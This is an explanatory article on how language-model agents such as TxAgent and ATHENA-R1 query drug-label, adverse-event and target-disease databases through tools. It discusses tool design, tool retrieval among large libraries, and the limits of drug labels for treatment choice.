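# Agentic retrieval for treatment decisions: how language models use drug, target and disease databases, and what makes their reasoning checkable

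## Background: treatment choice, language models and drug databases

In agentic retrieval for treatment decisions, a language model answers questions about drug treatment using biomedical databases as well as what it learned in training. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes answers by predicting the next piece of text. The model queries a database, uses the result to choose its next query, and stops when it has enough information to answer. The databases hold prescribing information, research on which proteins matter in which diseases, and reports of harm during treatment. The two systems with the fullest published record are TxAgent (March 2025) and its successor ATHENA-R1 (June 2026), both from Marinka Zitnik's group at Harvard Medical School.

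### What a treatment decision has to weigh

*An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (Gao, Noori and colleagues, 2026), which introduced ATHENA-R1, illustrates the problem of treatment choice with a 77-year-old man who has type 2 diabetes and early chronic kidney disease. His estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter, is 52 millilitres per minute, about half that of a healthy young adult. He takes metformin for the diabetes, and an ACE inhibitor and hydrochlorothiazide, both of which lower blood pressure. The question is whether any of these treatments should change.

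Metformin is suitable for his diabetes, but the kidneys have to clear it. If they do so too slowly, it builds up and can cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. US labels contraindicate metformin below an eGFR of 30 and advise against starting it between 30 and 45, so at 52 he can stay on it while his doctor monitors his kidney function. The other two drugs also carry risks. ACE inhibitors can raise potassium too much, especially in people with kidney disease. Diuretics such as hydrochlorothiazide raise uric acid, which would be a reason against using one if he also had gout. If his doctor wants to replace one of the three drugs, the new one must be safe to take with the other two.

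Age can change the dose. The label for the schizophrenia drug Cobenfy sets a lower maximum for elderly patients than for younger ones (100 mg/20 mg twice a day instead of 125 mg/30 mg) because older patients have a higher risk of urinary retention. *TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works through this example. For a woman of 30 on the same three drugs as the man of 77, pregnancy would be the first concern, because US labels for ACE inhibitors carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about injury to the fetus.

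Drug labels, the prescribing information that regulators approve, record most of these limits. They cover a drug's uses, doses, warnings, interactions, adverse reactions and contraindications, which are the conditions or other medicines that rule the drug out. The hard part is combining the relevant lines from several labels for one patient and knowing which line to look for next.

### Why an answer from memory is unsafe

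A language model's training data end at a fixed date, so the model can miss newer drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the cancer drug Bizengri (zenocutuzumab) in December 2024. Zitnik's group built TxAgent on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model whose training data stop in December 2023, so without outside help that model could only guess what Bizengri is for. A newer model's training data would include Bizengri but not drugs approved after its own cutoff. Information about older drugs also goes out of date, because manufacturers revise labels as evidence comes in; the FDA describes labelling as a "living document" in openFDA's *Drug Labeling Overview*. Developers could keep retraining their models, but Gao and colleagues point out that this is expensive and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old abilities.

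Language models also state false things as fluently as true ones. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists invented clinical details and badly calibrated confidence among the documented unsafe behaviours. In an example from the TxAgent paper, a 12-year-old boy has patchy hair loss and an inherited form of high cholesterol, and the question is whether he should avoid the corticosteroid triamcinolone or the cholesterol drug Zocor. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model working from memory, answered that both were safe because triamcinolone applied locally hardly reaches the bloodstream. TxAgent looked up the drug labels and chose triamcinolone as the one to avoid, citing the risk that it suppresses the hormone system that controls a child's adrenal glands.

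The example is less clear-cut than its developers present it, because a listed risk is not a contraindication and a dermatologist might well agree with DeepSeek-R1 about a small local injection. The answer's description of side effects as minimal and its omission of the adrenal risk are harder to defend, especially since the tone was the same as for a correct statement.

When a language model answers from memory, the reader has no source record to check the answer against, because the model's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights. If asked for a reference, the model predicts one as it predicts any other text. A statement in an answer is grounded if a retrieved record supports it. Answers from memory are not grounded, even when they are right, so a clinician who wants to be sure still has to look everything up.

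### Looking things up once, or in a loop

The older remedy is conventional retrieval, also known as retrieval-augmented generation. A developer cuts a collection of documents into passages and stores each one as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. For each question, a program searches once for the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the question, and the model then answers.

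The 77-year-old man's question names metformin, the ACE inhibitor and hydrochlorothiazide, so a single search may well return useful passages on all three, perhaps including the kidney limits. But if those passages suggest replacing hydrochlorothiazide, the replacement's label will probably be missing, because the question doesn't name that drug and there is no second search.

A tool is a named function, with a description and typed arguments, that a language model can ask a program to run. Developers package database queries as tools. A tool call is one request to run a tool. For this patient, the model might call *get_contraindications* with the drug name set to metformin, and the program would run the query and return the label text to the model. A system can make one such lookup or thirty.

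In agentic retrieval, the model makes tool calls in a loop, deciding after each result what to look up next and when to stop. In the example from the ATHENA-R1 paper, the system compares the ACE inhibitor, hydrochlorothiazide and possible alternatives. It checks whether calcium-channel blockers, another class of blood-pressure drug, interact with metformin, finds that they do not, and sets that concern aside. A clinician then interrupts to ask whether lactic acidosis is a real risk at this eGFR, and the system retrieves more evidence before recommending anything. It records its written reasoning, tool calls and their results in order, as a reasoning trace.

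The Bizengri question needs far less retrieval. TxAgent calls a tool that fetches the drug's indications, gets the current label, and reports that the drug treats non-small cell lung cancer and pancreatic adenocarcinoma. The approval covers only tumours with an NRG1 gene fusion, a restriction that the paper omits but a prescriber would need to know. One lookup is enough, and conventional retrieval over an up-to-date collection would have worked as well. The example therefore supports retrieval in general. The case for the loop has to come from patients like the 77-year-old man, where the second query depends on the answer to the first.

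Gao and colleagues give another reason to prefer tool calls: a stored collection of passages needs substantial reprocessing whenever its sources change, whereas a call goes to the live database. This advantage depends on where the text is stored, not on the loop, since one-pass and looping systems can each use either a live database or a stored collection. The two designs also overlap in practice. Ren and colleagues sort medical systems under headings that include retrieval-augmented generation and agentic pipelines, and they list four systems, including DrugGPT and MedRAG, under both.

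The loop has a price. Every extra step can return an error or an incomplete record, and later steps build on it.

### What the databases hold

Most of the information needed for the 77-year-old man's case is in drug labels. Two public services distribute US labels, which manufacturers submit to the FDA in a standard electronic format. openFDA, the agency's data service, converts the submissions into a form that programs can read, divides them into sections such as indications and adverse reactions, and updates the data weekly. DailyMed, run by the National Library of Medicine, publishes labels from the same submissions as web pages and downloadable files.

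TxAgent's developers describe such sources as verified, but openFDA states that the FDA has neither altered nor verified the text and that it may differ from the approved label. It also warns, "Do not rely on openFDA to make decisions regarding medical care." The National Library of Medicine does not review labels before publishing them on DailyMed, which refers readers to a separate FDA site, Drugs@FDA, for the latest approved version. Both services also include products that the FDA never approved. A statement based on openFDA therefore relies on the text a company last submitted. That text will usually match the approved label, but a system that treats it as certified cannot detect when it differs.

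Zitnik's group also writes that its tools cover all FDA-approved drugs since 1939. That date can only refer to when drugs gained approval, because the labels in openFDA date mostly from June 2009 onward, when public posting in the current format began. A drug that left the market before then will probably be missing.

The main US source on harms that appear after approval has been the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). An adverse event is a harmful occurrence during drug treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. Patients and health professionals report voluntarily, and manufacturers must normally pass on the reports they receive. openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* explains why these data are easy to misread. One report may list five drugs and three reactions without linking any drug to a particular reaction. Widely used drugs appear often because many people take them. Many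 events go unreported, so the reports can't be used to calculate how common a side effect is. If FAERS held many reports of kidney failure in people on metformin, that would be a reason to investigate, but it could not be used to work out the risk for the man of 77.

The FDA moved FAERS from quarterly to real-time publication in August 2025 (Yasinski, *The FDA’s Drug Adverse Event Database Is Now Updated in Real Time*). On March 11, 2026, it launched a successor, the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) (Oncology Practice Management, *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency*, 2026). AEMS is to replace seven separate databases, which by the FDA's count handled about 6 million reports a year in total. According to openFDA, the data in its programming interface are updated quarterly and lag by three months or more, so a tool that uses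 the interface can be months behind the FDA's own website.

Open Targets concerns an earlier stage of drug development. It is a partnership of academic institutes and drug companies. In 2023 its members were the European Bioinformatics Institute, the Wellcome Sanger Institute, GSK, Pfizer, Genentech, BMS and Sanofi, according to *EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2023*. Its free platform gathers and scores evidence that a target, meaning a molecule a drug could act on, plays a part in a disease. By Open Targets' count, the June 2026 release holds 78,691 targets, 47,080 diseases and disease features, 22,407 drugs and drug candidates, and 17.2 million associations between targets and diseases. The December 2024 release had 8.2 million associations, according to *Associations on the Fly*, a paper on the platform.

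Of the 42.4 million pieces of evidence in the 2026 release of Open Targets, 26.2 million (62%) come from text mining that looks for a target and a disease in the same passage of the scientific literature. About 2% come from clinical research on drugs. An association in Open Targets is a lead for researchers, but it is far from enough to justify a prescription. Open Targets (2026) also reports that it now uses a language model to extract links between drugs and diseases from trial records, which reduces false matches. A system querying the platform may therefore be reading another model's output.

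The Monarch Initiative, an international consortium, connects genes, diseases and phenotypes, the observable features of an organism, across humans and other species. Its best-known product is the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of bodily abnormalities. *The Monarch Initiative in 2019* reports that the ontology covers more than 7,000 diseases. Software can use it to compare a patient's features with known diseases even when the match is inexact. This can help diagnose a child who has unexplained symptoms and perhaps a rare disease, but it helps little with a man whose diagnoses are settled.

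Treatment guidelines are missing from this list. Gao and Zitnik (2025), in *TxAgent*, a post for general readers, write that the system's tool library includes updated clinical guidelines, but none of the sources they name (openFDA, Open Targets and the Human Phenotype Ontology) is a collection of guidelines. The gap matters because a drug's label sets out whether and how a patient may take it, but seldom settles which of several permitted drugs is the best first choice. For the 77-year-old man, that may be the main question.

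### From prescribing alerts to ATHENA-R1

Prescribing software checked for drug interactions long before language models existed. For rule-based alerts, experts write a list of drug pairs, and the software shows a warning when a new order contains one drug of a pair and the patient's record contains the other. Anyone can inspect the rules, and they give the same result every time, but they cover only the combinations somebody has entered. In GeneGPT (2023), Qiao Jin, Zhiyong Lu and colleagues at the National Library of Medicine prompted a language model with instructions and examples to write its own queries to the library's genetics databases. TxAgent applied this approach to drug treatment in March 2025, with 211 tools and fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of the desired behaviour. ATHENA-R1 followed in June 2026 with 212 tools and a different base model,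 Qwen3-8B. The dataset for its first stage of training has the same counts as TxAgent's, including 378,027 samples. ATHENA-R1 adds a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

Many others have built medical agents in the same years. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found 557 studies from January 2022 to July 2026 that met their definition. Most of the evidence in these studies comes from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels. Gao and colleagues accordingly describe ATHENA-R1 as a research system, not a reference tool for use at the point of care.

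## How a database becomes a tool the model can call

A language model can query a database only through tools. It picks a tool and fills in the arguments based on a few lines of description. If the description is misleading, the query will be wrong however good the database is.

### One tool, taken apart

In the TxAgent paper, Gao and colleagues publish the specification of *get_active_ingredient_by_drug_name*, a tool that looks up a medicine's ingredients. A one-sentence description explains what the tool fetches. The model must supply *drug_name*, a string (a piece of text), and may also supply *limit*, an integer that caps the number of records. Because the arguments have types, a program can reject a malformed call before it reaches the database. It can't catch a badly chosen value, because "metformin" and "that diabetes pill" are both valid strings.

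A specification also contains a mapping rule, which the model never sees, that converts the arguments into a database request. The paper prints an openFDA rule that fits a tool for dosage and storage. Under this rule, the program searches the brand-name and generic-name fields for the drug name and returns two sections of the label.

Cobenfy, the schizophrenia drug with a lower maximum dose for elderly patients, shows the rule at work. The model writes its call in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values:

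```
{"name": "get_dosage_and_storage_info",
 "arguments": {"drug_name": "Cobenfy"}}
```

Gao and colleagues do not print the request that follows, but in openFDA's query syntax the rule gives roughly this:

```
search = openfda.brand_name:"Cobenfy" OR openfda.generic_name:"Cobenfy"
limit  = 1
```

openFDA sends back a whole label record, with every section the manufacturer submitted. The program keeps the two sections in the rule, so the model receives something of this form:

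```
dosage_and_administration: (section text, with the maximum of
    125 mg/30 mg twice daily, or 100 mg/20 mg in elderly patients)
how_supplied: (section text on strengths, packaging and storage)
```

The result gives the lower maximum. TxAgent got the reason for it from another tool it called in the same step, *get_geriatric_use_info*, which returned the passage on urinary retention.

The model calls Open Targets tools the same way it calls openFDA tools, by writing a name and some arguments, because the specification leaves out how each database is queried. Open Targets accepts requests in GraphQL, a query language in which the sender lists the fields to return, so the mapping rule is a ready-made query with a blank in it. For *get_associated_phenotypes_by_disease_efoId*, the blank is a disease code, and the query returns the disease's name and the code, name and description of each associated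 phenotype. Open Targets sends back only the listed fields, whereas with openFDA the program trims the record after it arrives. The Monarch Initiative uses another request style.

A tool can also accept an ordinary sentence and work out the arguments internally. Vaccarella, Cantini and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAgent*, describe an agent whose search tool for the registry ClinicalTrials.gov works this way. A language model extracts the condition, the treatment and any trial number from the sentence, and a program checks these against a schema before sending the request. Even so, only 39% to 56% of calls across the agent's three tools succeeded at the first attempt, depending on which model ran the agent.

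### Names and codes

TxAgent's openFDA rule searches both the brand-name and generic-name fields because a question may use either name, such as Prozac or fluoxetine. Matching on names can still return too few or too many labels. A search for "paracetamol" will miss most US labels, which call the drug acetaminophen. A search for "metformin" matches labels from many manufacturers, as well as combination products such as sitagliptin with metformin. If the search is limited to one record, the ranking determines which label the model reads.

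RxNorm, the National Library of Medicine's standard vocabulary for medicines, handles this by giving each ingredient a code (6809 for metformin) and linking its synonyms to that code. Each strength, dose form and branded product has a separate code. openFDA attaches RxNorm codes to many label records, but the rule in the TxAgent paper uses only names. *Plan–Act–Verify* (2025) describes an agent that does have access to RxNorm, along with drug labels, Open Targets and a few other sources. The agent was built for CURE-Bench, a 2025 competition on treatment questions at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

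Open Targets identifies diseases by code, and many of the codes come from the Experimental Factor Ontology (EFO), a vocabulary that the European Bioinformatics Institute maintains. Alzheimer's disease is EFO_0000249 in a sample call on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Since hardly any doctor would type that, many questions need two lookups. Gao and colleagues give the example of finding protein targets for breast cancer, which no single TxAgent tool can do:

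1. TxAgent calls *get_disease_id_desc* with the disease name and receives the EFO code.
2. It searches the library for tools that link diseases to targets, and picks *get_associated_targets*.
3. It calls that tool with the code, receives a list of proteins with scores, and ranks them.

The model cannot write the call for targets until the code has come back, so a single round of retrieval would not be enough.

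Codes also differ between databases. *ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the tool library behind TxAgent, works through a question about the oxytocin receptor. The receptor's code is ENSG00000180914 in Open Targets, CHEMBL2049 in ChEMBL (a database of drug-like molecules), and AF-P30559-F1 in the AlphaFold collection of predicted protein structures. An agent needs a new lookup each time it moves from one database to another.

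The model could save a step by writing a code from memory, but a wrong code may belong to another disease, in which case the database returns a normal record and no error. Gao and colleagues therefore discarded any TxAgent training example in which a call used a code that had not appeared earlier in the text.

Drug labels pose a related problem because they describe conditions in prose. In one example, the patient had high blood pressure and second-degree AV block, a fault in the heart's electrical signalling, and TxAgent searched the contraindications sections of labels for "AV block". The US label for atenolol, a common blood-pressure drug, words this contraindication as "heart block greater than first degree", so a search for the exact phrase "AV block" would miss it.

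### ToolGen: writing the specifications by machine

Gao and colleagues judged it impractical to write 211 tools by hand, so they built ToolGen. It gives GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, three sets of instructions in turn and then passes the results to human experts.

In the summarising stage, GPT-4o reads a database's documentation and lists what the database could be used for, such as finding the phenotypes linked to a disease. In the generating stage, it turns each use into a name, a description, arguments and a mapping rule. For openFDA, GPT-4o is instructed to write two tools per label field, one that takes a drug and returns the field's text, and one that takes a search term and returns the drugs whose labels contain it. The paper's benchmark of drug questions draws on 35 label fields, which would make about 70 tools.

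The testing stage starts with the mapping rule. A program picks real drug names, disease names or codes and sends them to the database. If the database returns useful data, GPT-4o uses the data and the specification to write test questions and the calls that should answer them. The tool passes if those calls produce valid output, and ToolGen deletes it if any step fails. In the last stage, experts check whether the tool has a meaningful use, does what its description says and handles unexpected input.

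The automated test checks that a call returns a valid result, but not that it returns the right one. GPT-4o writes both the tool description and the test questions, so if it misunderstands a label field, the same mistake is likely to appear in both. The human reviewers have to catch such mistakes, and Gao and colleagues do not report how many tools the reviewers rejected or changed.

TxAgent's training data also included 20 versions of every tool's name, description and arguments, each reworded by a language model. This was meant to teach TxAgent to read whatever specification it is given instead of memorising 211 tool names. Developers can then add a tool without retraining the model.

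### From 211 tools to 2,777

The library, ToolUniverse, soon outgrew the system it served. In June 2025, Zitnik Lab's *ToolUniverse* (2025) announced that all of its more than 211 tools worked with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). By the end of September, the lab was advertising over 600. Gao and colleagues give the latest published count, 2,777, taken from the code repository on July 7, 2026. Of these, 474 concern drugs and pharmacology. Most of the library's tools (2,421) query datasets, and the rest include machine-learning models, scientific software and other agents. ATHENA-R1 uses only 212 tools. Anthropic's *ToolUniverse* (2026), the page from which users of its Claude models can add the library, still lists 600+ tools.

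MCP is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A server publishes a list of its tools, with their descriptions and argument types, and any AI application that supports the protocol can read the list and call the tools. ToolUniverse also accepts calls over the web and from Python code. Its current specifications add a return schema, which describes the structure of the result.

With this arrangement, models that Zitnik's group did not train can use the same tools. Gao and colleagues tested two general-purpose coding agents on 60 questions that require looking up information in biology databases. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, answered 56.7% correctly without ToolUniverse and 78.3% with it. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, improved from 81.1% to 92.8%. The questions involve no patients, so these gains don't show how well the agents would choose a treatment.

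ToolUniverse now has a successor to ToolGen that writes a new tool's code as well as its specification, and another program that rewrites tool descriptions to match how the tools behave in tests. Human experts still review each tool before it enters the library. For a tool built on an official source such as the FDA, they check that it returns the same records as the source, but not whether the records are correct. An openFDA tool can therefore pass review and still return label text that differs from the approved version.

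### One section or the whole label

Most of TxAgent's label tools return one or two sections, which keeps the text short but means a broad question takes many calls. Cofala, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *MedAI*, found this limiting when they entered TxAgent in CURE-Bench. They added a DailyMed tool that returns the complete label in one call but gives the model more text to process. They describe this trade-off without counting calls or words.

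Suppose a system has to look up the indications, contraindications, warnings, interactions and dosage for each of the three drugs in the previous section's example of a 77-year-old man. Tools that return one label section at a time would take 15 calls, though TxAgent can send several at once. Tools that return whole labels would take three, but a full US label for a modern drug often runs to more than 10,000 words, so the model might have to find a handful of relevant lines in about 30,000 words. TxAgent also has a limit on how much text it can take in. When results get too long, it replaces them with its own summaries, which can leave out an important line.

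With narrow tools, the model can also miss that line by calling the tool for the wrong section. Metformin's eGFR limit of 30 is in the label's contraindications section, but the advice to reassess whether to continue if eGFR falls below 45 during treatment is in the dosage section. If the man's eGFR dropped from 52 to 42, a call to *get_contraindications* would return the limit of 30, which he is above, but not the advice to reassess.

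Cofala and colleagues found that TxAgent with DailyMed scored higher than TxAgent alone on the competition's 459 validation questions. They credit better access to current label information, but DailyMed and openFDA publish the same manufacturers' submissions, so the gain more likely came from giving the model the whole document. The gain may also be smaller on new questions, because teams used the validation set to develop their systems.

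The agent in *Plan–Act–Verify* condenses retrieved text into length-capped snippets labeled with their source, and the model answers from those. Adding tools raised its score by an average of only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What a label cannot supply

Even the complete label of every drug would leave out much of what a doctor weighs. A label describes one product, and the trials in it often compare that product with a placebo. Labels in the current US format carry a standard caution that side-effect rates from different drugs' trials cannot be directly compared, because trial conditions differ.

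A system that reads labels side by side can easily make that comparison anyway. In the ATHENA-R1 paper, Gao and colleagues describe a 67-year-old man with heart failure and kidney disease who had just had bypass surgery and had been taking the ACE inhibitor lisinopril. ATHENA-R1 recommended enalapril, another ACE inhibitor, instead. Its rationale was that enalapril's effects on kidney tests were reversible and that its label listed no specific contraindication for chronic kidney disease, while reports of kidney dysfunction and high potassium were more frequent for lisinopril. But both labels warn about kidney function and potassium, and the contrast could come from the patients in each drug's trials or just from the wording. Showing that enalapril is safer for this man would take a trial comparing the two drugs directly.

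Labels also rarely rank drugs by preference. Amlodipine and chlorthalidone, two possible replacements for the 77-year-old man's hydrochlorothiazide, are both labeled for high blood pressure, and a doctor would use a guideline to choose between them. Cancer drugs are a partial exception because their labels often specify when in the course of treatment to use them. Bizengri, for example, is approved only for patients whose disease has progressed during or after earlier systemic treatment.

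Off-label use, or prescribing a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved, is legal and common in the United States. Labels mostly omit such uses, except to warn against particular ones. For example, amitriptyline is a standard treatment for nerve pain in clinical guidelines, but its US label lists only depression. A model that searched labels for drugs indicated for nerve pain would miss it and have no sign that anything was missing. To find it, a system needs tools that search guidelines or published trials.

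## How the model finds the right tool among hundreds

To call a tool, a language model needs the tool's description in its input, along with the question and everything it has retrieved so far. The description of the active-ingredient tool in the previous section takes up roughly 100 tokens (words or word fragments). At that rate, descriptions of all 211 of TxAgent's tools would take up about 20,000 tokens. They would fit within the 128,000-token input limit of Llama-3.1-8B, the model underneath TxAgent, but would leave less room for results. Gao and colleagues give the limit on input length as their reason for leaving them out. The 2,777 tools in the library of July 2026 would need about 280,000 tokens, which is more than the model accepts.

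Choosing from a long list is the harder problem for a small model. Gao and colleagues gave the whole tool library to ToolACE-8B and WattTool-8B, two models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same Llama model to call tools, and tested them on DrugPC, a benchmark of questions about drugs approved in 2024. When the questions had no answer options, ToolACE failed to produce a valid answer to 60.7% of them and WattTool to 56.6%. Both models also tended to repeat their first call until they ran out of rounds, so the test doesn't show how many of the failures were due to the length of the list.

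### How ToolRAG builds a shortlist

TxAgent sees a shortlist instead. It starts each question with a few built-in tools, and one of these, ToolRAG, searches the library for others. A search has four steps:

1. TxAgent writes what it needs in ordinary words, such as "dose limits for patients with poor kidney function", and passes this text to ToolRAG.
2. A second, smaller model turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers. It has already done the same for every tool description in the library.
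3. A program compares the new vector with each stored one and picks the ten closest.
4. The descriptions of those ten tools go into TxAgent's input and stay there for the rest of the question. TxAgent can call one or several of them, or search again.

Conventional retrieval finds passages of similar meaning in the same way. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a request with vector q and a description with vector d, it is

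cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| × |d|)

where |q| is the length of q, the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ². The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors here have more than a thousand numbers each. The example below uses three, and all of them are invented. The request about kidney function has the vector (2, 1, 2), whose length is 3.

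| Tool | Invented vector | Length | Sum of products | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *get_dosage_and_storage_info* | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | 14 | 14 / 15 = 0.93 |
| *get_contraindications* | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 8 | 8 / 9 = 0.89 |
| *get_associated_targets* | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | 0 | 0 / 9 = 0 |

Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps a tool description from scoring highly just because its vector contains large numbers. If ToolRAG returned two tools instead of ten, TxAgent would get the dosage and contraindications tools but not the one for protein targets. Those two would be the right pair for metformin, because its label gives kidney limits in both sections.

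The second model is gte-Qwen2-1.5B, a general-purpose model for producing such vectors. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on pairs of requests and tool descriptions. In each training batch, the description paired with a request counts as the right answer and the other descriptions count as wrong ones. Training moves the request's vector closer to the vector of the right description than to those of the others.

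The pairs came from TxAgent's own training data, but generating that data required a way to find tools. In the first round, Gao and colleagues used tools they could identify from the source material behind each question. They trained ToolRAG on the resulting pairs, used it to find tools in the next round, and repeated the process. They also prepared TxAgent for imperfect shortlists by adding unneeded tools to its training examples and shuffling the order of the tools.

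TxAgent can still pick the wrong tool from a good shortlist. In one example, a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy wanted a treatment that was not a steroid. TxAgent chose Duvyzat and had to check that it was suitable for a child. It first called *get_drug_name_by_pediatric_use*, which returned nothing relevant. It then searched again and found *get_pediatric_use_by_drug_name*, which confirmed that children can take the drug from the age of six. The two names contain the same words, but the first tool takes a statement about use in children and returns drugs, while the second does the reverse.

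### Matching words or matching meanings

Cofala and colleagues tested how much the retriever matters by replacing TxAgent's retriever with others for CURE-Bench, a competition on treatment questions. Each retriever received TxAgent's request unchanged and returned ten tool names, while the rest of the system stayed the same.

TxAgent's own retriever outperformed BM25 and the general-purpose dense retrievers, which compare vectors. BM25 is a standard search-engine formula that scores a text by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for length. It did worse than the dense retrievers, which scored about the same as each other.

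BM25 fails because each tool's description is only one or two sentences long. A request for "side effects in pregnancy", for example, shares no words with the right tool's description, "Retrieve adverse reactions for a given drug." A ten-page document about adverse reactions would probably use the phrase "side effects" somewhere, so BM25 would find it, but a single sentence has only one wording for each idea. Words that do match, such as "drug", occur in so many descriptions that they hardly help to tell the tools apart.

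ToolUniverse still offers a keyword search, which takes little compute. Zitnik Lab has improved it by reducing words to their stems, so that "contraindicated" can match "contraindications", and by giving extra weight to matches in a tool's name. Neither change helps it match synonyms. The library also offers a vector search like ToolRAG's and a third option, in which a language model reads a set of candidate tool descriptions and reasons about which tools fit the request. This third option handles vague or multi-part requests better, but the descriptions must again fit within the model's input limit.

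The win for TxAgent's own retriever is less informative than it looks, because the retriever was trained on this same library and, unlike its competitors, had labels for the correct tool calls. Cofala and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the final answers, not how often the right tool made the shortlist, so a correct guess after a failed search counts as a success.

Cofala and colleagues added a DailyMed tool with a one-sentence description, and the retriever found it even though the tool was new to it. This supports the claim that developers can add tools without retraining, at least for one tool whose purpose is easy to state. They also saw TxAgent choose an unsuitable tool when a better one was on the shortlist, an error that no retriever can prevent.

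### More tools helped, then hurt

Two experiments on the size of the tool library seem to contradict each other. Gao and colleagues gave TxAgent 10%, 20%, 50%, 75% and then all of its 211 tools, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. Accuracy rose on DrugPC and on TreatmentPC, a benchmark about choosing a drug for a particular patient. In *CureAgent*, a prize-winning CURE-Bench entry, Xie and Zhang (2025) moved TxAgent from the first version of ToolUniverse to the second, which has about three times as many tools, and accuracy on the competition's validation questions fell.

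| Experiment | Library | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | about 21 tools → 211 | DrugPC, multiple choice | 78.4% → 93.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | about 21 tools → 211 | TreatmentPC, multiple choice | 71.7% → 86.8% |
| Xie and Zhang | more than 200 → more than 600 | CURE-Bench validation set | 92.0% → 87.5% |

The added tools served different purposes, which explains most of the apparent conflict. Gao and colleagues wrote their benchmark questions from sections of drug labels, and with 21 tools TxAgent could not reach much of the text that held the answers. It scored 71.7% on TreatmentPC, no better than the 73.5% it scored with the full library when it had to answer in a single step. Each added tool had a fair chance of giving it access to a section that some question needed. With 211 tools, the library covered the labels well. The next 400 added much less for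 questions about treatment, and each was one more candidate for the shortlist.

The new tools were also unfamiliar. All 211 original tools had appeared in the training of both TxAgent and ToolRAG, so Gao and colleagues removed only familiar tools when they shrank the library. Xie and Zhang added hundreds that had not appeared in that training. TxAgent's training data included 20 rewordings of each tool to prepare it for unfamiliar ones, but rewording a drug-label tool does not expose the model to a different kind of tool. Existing tools may have changed too. For example, *get_active_ingredient_by_drug_name* in TxAgent's training appears in the 2026 library as *FDA_get_active_ingredient_info_by_drug_name*.

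Then there is the effect of numbers alone. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) contains a proof that the chance of the right tool ranking first falls with every irrelevant tool added, unless the retriever improves. The right tool wins only if its score s beats the scores of all N − 1 others, so

P(right tool first) = ∫ f(s) × F(s)^(N−1) ds

where f describes how the right tool's score is distributed and F(s) is the chance that an irrelevant tool scores below s. Since F(s) is less than 1 wherever the two kinds of score overlap, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller.

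A simplified example with an invented figure shows how a shortlist of ten tools becomes less reliable as the library grows. Suppose each irrelevant tool has a 1% chance of outscoring the right one. Among TxAgent's original 211 tools, the right one would rank first only 12% of the time but would almost always make the top ten. It would make the top ten about 92% of the time among 600 tools, and almost never among 2,777.

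The proof assumes that irrelevant tools are random and independent, but real ones are not. A tool for telescope images will almost never outrank a drug-label tool in a search about metformin. The danger comes from adding tools that do nearly the same job as the right one, because ten near-duplicates could fill the shortlist and push out a different tool that the question also needs. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models called tools less accurately as libraries grew, and also when researchers added tools with similar meanings. Zitnik Lab also says that overlapping functions make it hard to choose tools from ToolUniverse.

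The 4.5-point drop that Xie and Zhang measured between two versions of the library could also be partly due to settings or chance. It amounts to about 20 questions, and they call the experiment a preliminary stress test. Elsewhere in the paper, they count 73 TxAgent failures among the validation set's 413 multiple-choice questions, an accuracy of 82%. They don't explain why this is well below the 92.0% they report for the smaller library. On one of the competition's test sets, raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0.8 moved TxAgent's score from 59.2% to 65.2%.

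Unfamiliar and overlapping tools seem the most likely causes of whatever part of the drop is real, but Xie and Zhang did not isolate their effects. An experiment could do so by running TxAgent on its original 211 tools plus 400 unrelated ones, then on the original tools plus 400 near-duplicates, and repeating both tests after retraining the retriever on all the tools.

The coding-agent test in the previous section doesn't answer this question, because it compared agents with and without ToolUniverse, and those agents ran on much stronger models than TxAgent does.

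### Searching a larger library

If the problem is the number of tools, a system can narrow the library before ranking anything. *AnyAct* (2026) describes a hierarchical search that groups tools by the server that supplies them. A language model reads a short summary of every group and picks the relevant ones, and a vector search then ranks only the tools in those groups. For the 77-year-old man with diabetes and kidney disease, the first stage might keep drug labels and adverse events and drop genomes and protein structures. The model reasons about what the question needs, which a vector comparison can't do, and it doesn't have to score thousands of tools one by one. But if the first stage drops the wrong group, the second stage can't find the right tool. Xie and Zhang propose a similar scheme that groups tools by clinical category, but they had not yet tested it.

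Hierarchical search helps less with overlapping tools, because near-duplicates will often be in the same group. The obvious fix is to merge them, and *SSR* (2026) lists a method, ToolScope, that does this and then filters the remaining tools by context. Merging needs care in a drug library, because a system may need the openFDA tools for some questions and the DailyMed tool for others. *SSR* also lists ToolDreamer, which addresses the difference in wording between requests and tool descriptions, and work on varying the length of the shortlist for each request. A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but it gives the model more to choose from.

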